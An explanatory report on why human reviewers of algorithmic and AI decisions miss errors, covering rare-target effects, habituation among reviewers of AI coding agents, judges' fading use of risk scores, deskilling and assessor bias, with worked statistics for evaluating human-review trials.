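Reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are fresh and have plenty of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, or the rare-target effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such searches from older vigilance experiments, whose signals came and went. Screeners can examine each image until they are ready to move on.

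Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They gave fictitious names to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but the software identified a test case only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before then. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

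The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images and the researchers combined their judgements. Both individuals and groups missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, 10 percent of images contained targets and individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining their judgements increased the misses because the typical individual was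 wrong.

### A higher threshold for calling something wrong

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory calls the amount they demand the decision criterion. Suppose a reviewer feels some suspicion about each decision and reports an error when that suspicion exceeds the criterion. Suspicion averages 0 for correct decisions and 2 for wrong ones, and in both cases follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, written d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity.

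A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should put the cut-off at:

Cut-off = d′/2 + ln[(1 − e)/e] / d′

Here e is the algorithm's error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. A decision at this cut-off is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the reviewer should override only when suspicion is above it. The table gives results for the same reviewer, with d′ = 2, at three error rates.

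| Algorithm's error rate | Cut-off | Catch rate (c) | Wrong-override rate (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 2.6 | 28% | 0.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. If missed errors and needless overrides count equally, missing most errors at the 4 percent rate is the best policy, because a lower cut-off would add more needless overrides than it would catch errors. An agency that considers a missed error worse than a needless override would want a lower cut-off.

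Experiments suggest that people move in this direction, although they don't calculate a cut-off. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

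The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right, probably because this taught them how rare the targets were. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells in which neither novices nor experts changed their criterion significantly without feedback. Caseworkers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so their criterion may shift less than the laboratory average. However, Evans and colleagues found many more misses in a clinic where radiologists don't get feedback after each case.

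Another explanation is that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer ones. Either explanation predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors in real use than in a trial full of errors.

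### Laboratory and clinic

A change of criterion seems to account for only part of the difference that Evans and colleagues found. Their pooled error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion, they would have missed about 23 percent of cancers in the laboratory instead of 12. The numbers are small and combine different radiologists, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that something else helped them in the laboratory.

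The radiologists may have performed differently because they knew they were taking a test. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should care more about patients who seem real. But evidence on observation suggests that professionals often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them.

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. The set contained an unusually high share of cancers. The radiologists performed worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, and they differed more from one another.

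Gur and colleagues compared overall performance, including false alarms, while Evans and colleagues found the large difference in missed cancers alone. Laboratory readers could find more cancers by recalling more women and still perform worse overall. The choice of cases in Gur and colleagues' study may also have favoured the clinic, since a cancer often enters hospital records because a radiologist found it. A laboratory test can therefore misstate clinical performance in either direction.

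### Checking AI outputs at different error rates

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers did not consistently become more alert as an AI made more errors. In the study, 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. It was then right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

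The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they caught 58 percent of its errors there. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the bad advice was making the final answers less accurate. Only 6 of the 48 physicians said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

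Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A reviewer's criterion may depend on the error rate the reviewer expects, which can differ greatly from the real one. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the error rate, because the blocks always came in the same order and the last one also paired sounds with the wrong pictures. Each physician also saw only one AI error in the first block, too few to measure an individual's catch rate when the AI is reliable.

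Very unreliable advice may be worse than none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that automation stops helping when its reliability falls below roughly 70 to 75 percent. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance in face-matching experiments dropped steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. It also notes that participants may agree with the AI more readily in experiments because mistakes have no consequences.

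Whether reviewers catch an error depends on how easy it is to see as well as how often errors occur. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained confident. An agency that plants obvious errors, such as a claimant born in 2090, will learn little about whether its reviewers catch plausible ones.

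Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a correction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of those ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. However, they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17 percent of the cases without one. A trial that counts disagreement with an error as catching it could therefore greatly overstate how many errors review corrects.

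### What planted errors do to the measurement

Planting errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. In the earlier test of 1,000 decisions, raising the error rate from 4 to 20 percent would cut the margin of error from about 15 percentage points to about 7. But more frequent errors can change how reviewers work.

The reviewer in the table would catch 62 percent of errors in a trial with a 20 percent error rate, but 28 percent in service, where the error rate is 4 percent. An agency that applied the trial's catch rate to its 400 annual errors would expect reviewers to correct 248 of them, but they would correct 111. If it also applied the trial's wrong-override rate, it would expect reviewers to spoil 434 correct decisions and would conclude that review adds 186 errors a year. In service, they would spoil only about 46 and prevent a net 65 errors. Planting errors in a trial can therefore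 overstate the catch rate and understate the net value of review.

Experiments support the idea that extra targets change both detection and false alarm rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. A trial that plants many errors and gives reviewers feedback nearly reproduces that method. Airport screeners routinely see simulated threats in their normal work, but an agency's reviewers stop seeing planted errors if it removes them when the trial ends.

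Researchers can avoid most of the change by planting errors slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, though they needed nine months to collect one reading of each of 100 cases. Alternatively, they could use the planted errors to estimate d′, which seems to change less than the criterion, and measure the wrong-override rate in ordinary work, where correct decisions are plentiful. Under the bell-curve model, the catch rate in service would be:

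c = Φ(d′ + z(w))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. With d′ = 2 and w = 0.5 percent, the formula gives the 28 percent in the table. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.8 in the laboratory and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent in the clinic. From these values, the formula predicts that radiologists would find 83 percent of the cancers in the clinic, but they found 70 percent.

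## How scrutiny changes over months of use

Reviewers' attention can fade within a session and fall when errors are rare. Reviewers also change over months as they get used to a system and decide how far to rely on it, which can make their review more or less valuable.

### Four processes that look alike

Reviewers may approve more of an algorithm's decisions in their sixth month than in their first for several reasons. The novelty may have worn off, since people look closely at a new system and most training and reminders come around its launch. Reviewers may have become habituated, opening fewer documents because hundreds of earlier checks found no problems. They may have learned the task and stopped querying correct decisions. Or they may have come to trust the system because it has been reliable.

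Approval rates can't distinguish between these. In the table, an agency's reviewers again check 10,000 decisions a year. The first row is the starting point, and the others are made-up versions of a later year.

| Situation | Algorithm's error rate | Catch rate (c) | Wrong-override rate (w) | Share approved | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 50% | 2% | 96.1% | 392 |
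| Reviewers have learned the task | 4% | 60% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 208 |
| Reviewers inspect less | 4% | 30% | 1.75% | 97.1% | 448 |
| The algorithm has improved | 2% | 50% | 2% | 97.0% | 296 |

Approvals rise by about one percentage point in each of the later rows. In one of those rows, reviewers nearly halve the number of errors, and in another they leave more errors than the algorithm made.

To find out which row it is in, the agency needs monthly figures for the catch rate, the wrong-override rate and the algorithm's error rate. Time spent on each case is useful only alongside these figures, because reviewers work faster when they have learned the task as well as when they scrutinize less.

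Habituation and earned trust are hard to separate because both lead reviewers to check less after a long run of good outputs. The best evidence comes from how reviewers respond when the system gets worse. Those whose trust depends on its performance should start checking again, while habituated reviewers will keep approving because they no longer look closely enough to notice the decline.

Reviewers who join late can help show whether behavior changed because novelty faded. If a reviewer hired in the tenth month behaves as the original reviewers did in their first month, the change comes with each person's own experience. If the new reviewer behaves as the original reviewers do now, something about the office or the algorithm has changed. However, new staff also learn habits from their colleagues, so they may behave alike even if the office and the algorithm have stayed the same.

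Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running their experiment with programmers, and found mixed reasons for checking its work less. One person checked at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In this case, earned trust turned into habituation. Others knew they were checking too little and attributed it to time pressure or low stakes. Another began verifying again after the AI cited an article that did not exist, but the researchers could not tell how long such renewed care lasts.

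### Approvals of code written by AI agents

Software development has some of the best records of how reviewers change. AI coding agents write code and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer approves it, asks for changes or just comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub for the first seven months of 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents, 11,429 reviews in total.

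Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided the reviews into ten groups by experience. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of pull requests in the earliest group and 42.4 percent in the latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. When they compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. This increase is smaller because each half covers a wider range of experience than each of the ten groups.

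About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and 20 percent didn't change. The typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so chance accounts for some of the individual differences.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling 22 percent, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Yu and colleagues think this is better explained by habituation than by earned trust, because reviewers who had come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. They also found that the more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.56).

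The fall in comments adds less evidence than it seems to, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they find problems in it. Comments should therefore fall whenever approvals rise, whatever the reason. If approvals never carried a comment, the other reviews in the earliest group must have averaged 1.40 comments. If that average stayed the same while approvals rose to 42.4 percent, the overall average would drop to 0.81, which is almost all of the observed fall. Approvals do sometimes carry comments, so the rise in approvals explains a smaller part of the decline than this calculation suggests. Comparing the number of comments on approved changes early and late would be a better test.

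The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of this is waiting time. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or were putting off routine requests from agents, and that they may have spent less time reading the code once they got to it. The records don't include reading time.

Yu and colleagues found that pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in approvals. They also modeled each reviewer's approvals using both experience and calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers and with date for 46 percent. This suggests that experience is the better explanation, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with so few reviews per person.

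In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8 percent of human pull requests and 30.7 percent of those from agents. By June, approval of human pull requests had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents, which reached 41.7 percent in July. So reviewers did not become more lenient overall. But the comparison is between groups of reviewers, because only 26 people reviewed enough agent code in both periods to be tracked individually. The human-written changes may also have become harder if developers increasingly gave the easy work to agents.

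Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, a gap they call crucial. All the agents received updates in 2025. If they were producing better code by the summer, reviewers were right to approve more of it, and the records would look much the same as if only the reviewers had changed. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewers had changed. It could equally mean that all three agents improved, and the comparison rests on only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent.

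The study also leaves out anyone who stopped reviewing the agents' code before their tenth review, which may include people who found the code poor. Those who continued are more likely to be people whose opinion of the agents was improving.

Yu and colleagues recommend that teams flag long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second look. But in an agency where 4 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still approve the next 50 decisions in a row 13 percent of the time. Long runs are expected when a good reviewer checks a good system, so a second look is useful only if someone checks the cases for errors instead of counting approvals.

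### Whether the comments became vaguer

A habituated reviewer might write vaguer comments before approving more often, in which case an organisation could use the wording as an early warning. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang tested this on the same reviews. They scored 10,104 comments on how varied their vocabulary was, how much information their words carried, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked for action.

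None of the four scores declined steadily with experience. They were also flat when the researchers looked only at longer comments or only at medium-length ones. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest group of reviews and 17.5 in the latest. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but those comments were about as long and as specific as before. This is some evidence against the idea that they had stopped reading carefully, although someone who skims most changes can still write a good comment on the few that look wrong.

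The researchers then used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments of similar meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would if the comments were in random order. But reviewers changed in different directions, with no common drift towards, for example, brief praise. The change may simply reflect new subject matter, because someone who reviews login code in February and payment code in June will write about different things.

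Yu, Liu and Zhang also found that changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were, with little sign of the reverse. An agency that relies on its reviewers' notes to detect declining scrutiny would probably notice too late, if at all.

Approval rose gradually and was still rising in the last tenth of the reviews, so seven months was apparently not long enough for these reviewers to reach a steady state.

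### Judges who stopped following the scores

Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions after risk assessments became mandatory in 2011, but much of the change faded within five years. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

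An evaluation that ended after those first months would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained less than five years later. It would have accurately measured how judges respond to a new tool but overstated the lasting effect of the state's reform.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found a similar pattern in Virginia, where courts used risk scores in sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. The state recommended alternatives to jail or prison for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Defendants just above and just below it were almost identical apart from the recommendation, so the difference in their sentences shows how much judges followed the tool. Those just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

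Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for overlapping two-year periods. The difference was largest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the first two years of statewide use, and had already shrunk in the next period. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of jail also fell gradually, from between 45 and 50 percent in the early years to between 35 and 40 percent by 2017.

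They offer two explanations. The tool may have stood out at first because it was new and because training sessions reminded judges to use it, which would make the change a fading novelty effect. Or judges may have lost trust in the tool after trying it and not finding it useful. The records include sentences but not what judges thought of the scores, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

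Other findings from Virginia give some support to the second explanation. Researchers found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending. The score separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, but it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, so a judge who tried it would have had little chance to see it work. Judges also had aims that the tool didn't reflect. It treated youth as a strong sign of risk, but judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. One judge, speaking to researchers, compared using the score to going to psychics. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

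The opposite trends in courts and in code review may have the same cause, which is that people drift towards whatever takes the least effort or carries the least personal risk. A judge who receives a score still has to make the decision, and the easiest way is to decide as before. Judges also told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who then commits a crime does more damage to a judge's career than detaining someone who would not have committed one. For a code reviewer with a queue, the easiest thing is to approve the finished work. If this explanation is right, the design of the job determines whether people come to follow the algorithm more or less.

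Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it suggests that an agency should look mainly at the evidence on code reviewers if its caseworkers are given a finished decision to approve, and at the evidence on judges if they get a risk score and decide the claim themselves.

### Clinicians and decision support

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that advises clinicians, such as warnings about drug interactions. Most evaluations of this software treat use as something that either happens or doesn't. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) argue in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* that this overlooks changes in the technology and its users' needs. They sort the influences on use into early, mid-term and sustained periods.

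Early on, clinicians were concerned with whether the system was easy to use and fitted into their work. Later, workplace culture and individual clinicians' habits mattered more. This matters for short trials because an organisation can often fix the early problems. Reviewers who ignore a tool in its first month because it takes six clicks to open may use it a great deal once it takes one. A short trial would then understate what the tool can do, for a reason unrelated to how much the reviewers trusted it.

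Influences that arise later are harder to predict from a trial. If experienced staff in an office tend to dismiss a tool's warnings, new colleagues will probably learn to do the same, and a trial with hand-picked volunteers won't show this. The review by Newton and colleagues is about what leads clinicians to accept and use these systems, but even constant use doesn't ensure better decisions, because a clinician can follow a system's bad advice along with the good.

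### Losing the skill to work without help

Reviewers who rely on an algorithm for long enough may also become worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 Polish study of doctors who used detection software in colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that after the software became routine, the doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If that fall is real, then in roughly one patient in 17 the doctors missed a precancerous growth they would previously have found.

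Sánchez classes the result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations. The Polish researchers compared colonoscopies before and after clinics got the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, once a clinic has the software, doctors may examine different kinds of patients without it than they did before. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

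A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The software was GI Genius, the system in the Stanford evaluation. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, the rate Norway's national registry uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

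| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). They still seem to do better in the last phase than in the first, but their patients were older by then, and older people have more polyps. After adjustment for such differences, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34). This counts against the lasting improvement that Pedersen and colleagues had expected, as well as against lost skill. The experienced doctors neither gained from the software nor did significantly worse after it was removed.

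The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from about 28 to 23 percent, which is close to the Polish result. The experienced doctors averaged about 180 colonoscopies with the software and the inexperienced doctors about 90, so a loss that takes years to develop would not have appeared. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

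People can also learn from the software they use. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors in Kraków and found that those who had trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. Differences in talent among so few people could easily explain the result, but it agrees with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which medical students who trained with AI became better at diagnosing lung cancer.

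Even a long trial of algorithmic help can give misleading results if reviewers lose skill. Suppose caseworkers get 80 percent of cases right without help and 84 percent with it. After a year of constant help, their unaided accuracy falls to 77 percent, while their accuracy with help stays at 84. Researchers who then randomise which cases come with help will measure a benefit of 7 points. But the agency's decisions are only 4 points better than they would have been without the tool, and the other 3 points are the unaided accuracy the caseworkers have lost. A short trial at the start would have measured the tool's benefit correctly but would not have detected the later dependence on it.

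To catch a wrong automated decision, a reviewer usually needs to know how to make the right one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents lose the abilities that overseeing requires. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when it fails. They also describe approval fatigue, in which an agent asks permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. They worry that careless approvals could reinforce a system's mistakes, because developers train AI systems on human feedback.

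Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on automation and users' own accounts, but they don't count how often experienced users approve an agent's actions. The code-review records come closer, but they cover finished work that an agent submits, while approval fatigue arises from requests that interrupt a user while the agent is working. Someone who approves 30 small steps in an hour may become habituated much faster than someone who reviews 17 pull requests in half a year.

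### Which way a short trial errs

When an agency compares human review with automation alone, the main danger is that reviewers will inspect less over the months, so that a short trial overstates the lasting catch rate. The overstatement should be largest where errors are rare and reviewers never learn which ones they missed, because nothing then interrupts the habit of approving. Its size depends on how quickly the catch rate falls and where it settles. The agency can put this into a formula once it has measured the catch rate at several points in time.

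A short trial also overstates the value of review if the algorithm later improves. When the error rate falls from 4 to 2 percent, reviewers have half as many errors to catch but about as many correct decisions that they could wrongly override. In the table at the start of this section, reviewers whose catch rate and wrong-override rate stay the same go from preventing a net 8 errors a year to adding a net 96.

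A trial can understate the value of review if reviewers overturn too many decisions at first. New reviewers who distrust the algorithm or don't know the rules well will change many correct decisions, and they may stop doing so with practice. Suppose that between the first month and the twelfth, the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn falls from 2 to 1 percent. For every 10,000 decisions, 400 of them errors, reviewers would correct 40 fewer errors but wrongly overturn 96 fewer correct decisions, so net errors prevented would rise from 8 to 64. An agency that tracked only the catch rate would think its reviewers were getting worse.

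The courts in Kentucky and Virginia show how a short trial of algorithmic help can overstate the tool's influence. It also overstates the benefit of good advice or the harm of bad advice, since both fade as people stop following the tool. A short trial instead understates the tool's effect where reviewers need time to learn it, where the organisation fixes early faults, or where people rely on the tool more once it covers all their cases, as in the treatment exposure model of Raji and Liu.

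For automated decisions with an approve button, a short trial is more likely to overstate the catch rate than understate it, because the code reviewers had a similar job and became steadily more likely to approve over seven months. This evidence is only moderate, since nobody knows how many of the extra approvals were mistakes. We have no comparable record for the wrong-override rate, so it is less certain whether a short trial overstates or understates net errors prevented, especially where reviewers start out suspicious of the algorithm.

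## Blinding the people who judge the outcomes

Like the code-review records, the records of a human-review experiment don't show which of a reviewer's decisions were mistakes. The outcome assessor has to judge which were, and may favour one side after learning who made each decision.

The net value of review depends only on the cases where the reviewer and the algorithm disagree, since review changes nothing in the others. Suppose there are 100 disagreements and the reviewer is right in 60. Review has corrected 60 errors and added 40, a net gain of 20. If the assessor knows which decision was the reviewer's and wrongly sides with the reviewer in 10 of the other 40 cases, review will appear to have corrected 70 errors and added 30, a net gain of 40. Those 10 mistakes double the measured gain because each one counts an added error as a corrected one.

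If R is the number of disagreements in which the reviewer is right, A the number in which the algorithm is right, and q the share of A that the assessor wrongly awards to the reviewer, then:

Measured net gain = R − A + 2qA

An assessor with the opposite bias, who wrongly sides with the algorithm in a quarter of the 60 cases, would report 45 against 55, making review look harmful. A careless but even-handed assessor who gets a tenth of all rulings wrong would report 58 against 42, a net gain of 16. Favouritism can therefore move the result in either direction, while even-handed errors shrink it.

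A larger experiment reduces the chance error relative to the net gain, but not the error from favouritism. With 100 disagreements, the net gain of 20 has a margin of error of about 19 from chance alone. With 1,000 disagreements, a true net gain of 200 would have a margin of about 61, but the favouritism in the example would add another 200.

### Assessors who see an earlier answer

Case files often contain the reviewer's notes, so an assessor who opens the file may read the reviewer's answer before forming a view. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial of this effect on experts. In the trial, 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, each diagnosed 18 biopsies twice, at least a year apart. The second time, some cases came with another specialist's diagnosis, which was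 always either more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis.

Dermatopathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe as those who saw none. Those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs milder. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The pattern was similar among doctors who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the researchers recommend hiding the first opinion from anyone asked to give an independent second one.

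Seeing the algorithm's answer has a similar effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with the language model GPT-4's by 40 percent. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them.

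The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 answers against each set of human labels, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The average score was 0.47 against labels people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against labels people had chosen after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

The workers with suggestions did not seem careless. They failed comprehension checks no more often than the other workers and took longer over each quote, though partly because they had an extra question to answer. But the task had many defensible answers and the workers weren't specialists. Suggestions would probably sway an assessor less when applying a clear benefit rule, but might sway one as much when judging whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job.

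Agreement among assessors does not protect against bias if they all saw the same answer before judging. All five workers chose 38 percent of GPT-4's labels when those labels were already highlighted on the screen, compared with 8 percent when they were not. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), three people checked labels that models had already attached to text, and a majority declined to confirm less than 5 percent of the labels. People who labelled text from scratch agreed far less.

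### Re-examining only the disagreements

Assessors' time is expensive, so an agency may send them only the cases where the reviewer changed the decision. Accurate assessors could then measure the net gain but not the catch rate.

In the earlier example, reviewers who catch half of the agency's 400 errors and wrongly override 1 percent of its correct decisions change 296 decisions out of 10,000. The assessor finds that 200 of the changes were right and 96 were wrong, which gives the correct net gain of 104. But nobody re-examines the 9,704 decisions that the reviewers approved, which include the 200 errors they missed. The agency would count only 200 errors, all of them caught, and report a catch rate of 100 percent instead of 50.

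Checking a random sample of the approved decisions fixes this, but it takes a lot of extra work. If the assessor also checks 500 of them, about 10 will turn out to be wrong, which puts the number of missed errors between about 80 and 320 and the catch rate between 38 and 72 percent.

In a similar practice called discrepant resolution, medical laboratories compare a new test with an older one and run a third test only on samples where the two differ. The third test can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but laboratories never run it on samples that both tests got wrong, so the new test's score can only improve. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a methods review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution because it gives biased estimates. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems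 with this practice.

Laboratories still retest discrepant results and revise a test's performance figures afterwards. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes retesting 62 discrepant results, after which the new test's agreement with positive results improved to 95.3 percent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a safer approach, in which the researchers investigated the discrepancies but left the performance figures unchanged.

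Choosing cases by disagreement can bias a comparison even when the assessors are blinded. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) built its test set largely from texts on which the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and people relabelled the texts without seeing the model's answers. The researchers warn that Claude's score on this set should be read with caution because its answers helped to choose the texts. In a human-review experiment, researchers can safely include extra disagreements if they record what share of each kind of case they sampled and weight the results accordingly.

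### Counting the reviewer's change as the correction

The cheapest method uses no assessor and treats every change a reviewer makes as a caught error. In the example with 100 disagreements, the agency would report a net gain of 100 instead of 20. This amounts to setting q to 1 in the formula, as if an assessor always sided with the reviewer. It makes the wrong-override rate zero by definition, so a reviewer who changed decisions at random would appear to do good work. Reviewers who learn that their changes count as successes also have a reason to make more of them.

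Changes are still worth recording, as long as something else shows whether they were improvements. The heart-scan trial at Cedars-Sinai counted the cardiologists' changes and also compared their final figures with an earlier independent reading. In *HOLogicBench* (2026), a person checked a model's notes on the errors in 64 AI outputs, with the notes in view, and agreed with the model in 89 percent of cases about whether an output contained a definite error. The researchers did not automatically adopt the person's proposed changes, and they describe the 89 percent as agreement rather than accuracy.

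### Trials with blinded and unblinded assessors

Medical researchers have measured assessors' bias in trials where blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 such trials with usable data, with 4,391 patients in total. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

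For each trial, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64 (interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose that treatment fails in 50 percent of the control group and, according to blinded assessors, in 44 percent of the treated group. With the average bias, unblinded assessors would put the treated group's failure rate at 34 percent, which would raise the apparent benefit from 6 percentage points to 16.

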